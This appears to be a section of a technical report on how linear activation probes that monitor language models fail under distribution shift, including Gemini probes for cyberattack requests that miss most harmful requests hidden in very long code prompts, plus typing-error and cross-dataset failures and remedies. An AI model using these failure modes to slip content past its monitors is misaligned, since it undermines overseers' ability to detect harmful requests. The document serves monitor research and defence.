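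Some probes did worse than chance. For example, a final-layer probe trained on the other task scored −0.14 on short answers. Mean-zero noise that is independent of the input can push a linear probe's ranking towards chance but not below it, so a clearly negative score suggests that the relation between the features and the label changed.

Long answers also expose a problem with the labels. The table uses an automatic score for factual consistency to define correctness. When a language model judged correctness instead, in both training and testing, results on the medical questions rose from 0.04 to 0.31 for probes trained on nine other datasets, and from 0.19 to 0.46 for probes trained on the other task. Part of a probe's apparent failure to generalise can therefore come from a label that means different things in different datasets.

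Simple design choices only partly fixed the probe's poor transfer to the other task. Probes that averaged activations over the answer's tokens scored 0.25 on that task, while probes that read only the last token scored 0.09, although the two scored almost the same on data from the training task. Probes on middle layers also transferred better than probes on the final layer. Using four times as much training data of the same kind raised the score on the other task only from 0.30 to 0.32.

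Regularization had a limited effect too. For linear probes fitted by solving the least-squares equations, a ridge penalty raised the score on the other task from 0.05 to 0.11, and keeping only the main principal components raised it to 0.16. Gradient descent reached 0.26. Regularization also improved results on familiar data, so it probably helped by reducing overfitting to the 1,800 training examples. On short answers, the model's own token probabilities scored 0.57 without any training, higher than every probe trained only on other tasks.

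In their typing experiments, David and colleagues also trained their linear probe on all but one of their datasets and tested it on the one left out. On the seven datasets with both classes, the average true-positive rate at 1% false positives was 38.9% without typing errors, compared with 97.4% when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. Testing on new data lowered the rate by about 58 points, while typing errors lowered it by 12. The fixed suffix, which removed 95% of the loss from typing errors, raised the rate on new datasets only to 47.2%.

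### Short training prompts, long prompts in use

A change in input length alone can be a distribution shift. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini. Nearly all their training prompts were short. They then tested the probes on long prompts, in which a request appeared before, after or inside large amounts of code. Comparable prompts without a harmful request averaged over 900,000 tokens.

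| Probe | Missed, short prompts | Missed, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, then maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

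The failure of the plain average follows from arithmetic. If a request takes up a share q of the tokens, the average activation is

q × (average over the request) + (1 − q) × (average over the code)

When a 1,000-token request sits in a 900,000-token prompt, q is about 0.001, so the request moves the score by about a thousandth of what it would on its own. This shrinks the signal, whereas noise would leave it intact and add variance. The thresholds came from short prompts, but a new threshold would help only if the average scores of different pieces of code varied by less than that shift.

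Taking a maximum avoids the dilution but creates more opportunities for false alarms. If each position independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold by accident, a prompt with 900,000 positions has a 59% chance of at least one false alarm. Averaging within short windows before taking the maximum reduces false alarms while keeping the request's signal strong.

Training on long prompts also worked, but at 22 times the training cost. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a better way of combining tokens solves the length problem, but that handling other changes in the data also requires varied training examples.

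### Matching the remedy to the problem

A remedy for one disturbance can make another worse. Averaging over all tokens almost eliminates the harm from a few typing errors, but it also caused the linear Gemini probe to miss 99% of long attacks. For each problem, the table lists the result that identifies it and the remedies that worked in these experiments.

| Problem | Typical test result | What helped |
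|---|---|---|
| Rounding, same text | Rare flips, close to the threshold | A more precise number format, if any remedy is needed |
| Rounding that changes generated text | Flips mostly where tokens differ | Removing the divergence in float32 |
| A few typing errors near the end | Large loss when reading one token | Pooling, a fixed suffix, training on mistyped text |
| Typing errors throughout | Losses even with pooling | Attention or a maximum, in part |
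| Much longer prompts | Misses or false alarms rise with length | Windowed maximum, training on long prompts |
| New datasets or tasks | A new probe succeeds where the old one fails | Middle layers and averaging over the answer, in part |

The result in the last row needs careful interpretation because refitting, for example on mistyped text, can also help against noise. With paired activations, one can check whether the difference between the class means has stayed the same. If it has and the refitted probe does better, the probe is adapting to the noise covariance. Without pairs, it is hard to tell this apart from a change in the difference between the means.

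### Testing whether low-variance axes are to blame

Neither the rounding study nor the typing study shows that small eigenvalues caused the probes' errors. Khatri measured the noise only along high-variance axes. David and colleagues measured angles, which don't show how much of the disturbance lies along each axis of the data. Their single-position probe could have failed because it had large weights on low-variance axes, or because typing errors produced large changes along high-variance axes.

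We can distinguish these explanations using paired activations. We first find the eigenvectors of the within-class covariance on separate clean data and choose a group of low-variance axes. We then calculate the part of each score that comes from those axes, and compare their share of the noise variance with their share of the clean score's within-class variance.

If the feature cloud's variances of 1.9 and 0.1 are taken as the within-class variances, the short axis provides 50% of the clean score's variance for the readout that isolates "is harmful" from "sounds harmful". Under isotropic noise, the same axis provides 95% of the score's noise variance, so the small eigenvalue is responsible for most of the noise. If the noise covariance is instead proportional to the within-class covariance, the short axis provides 50% of both the clean variance and the noise variance. When noise is correlated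 across axes, the parts of the score from different axes can be correlated, so the covariance between them should be reported along with the shares.

A second check is to refit the probe with a range of ridge penalties. If the noise reaches the probe through low-variance axes, a stronger penalty should reduce the loss under the disturbance, though it may lower accuracy on clean inputs. If the weights on those axes shrink but the loss stays the same, the noise is coming through other axes, and probing a different position or layer is more likely to help.
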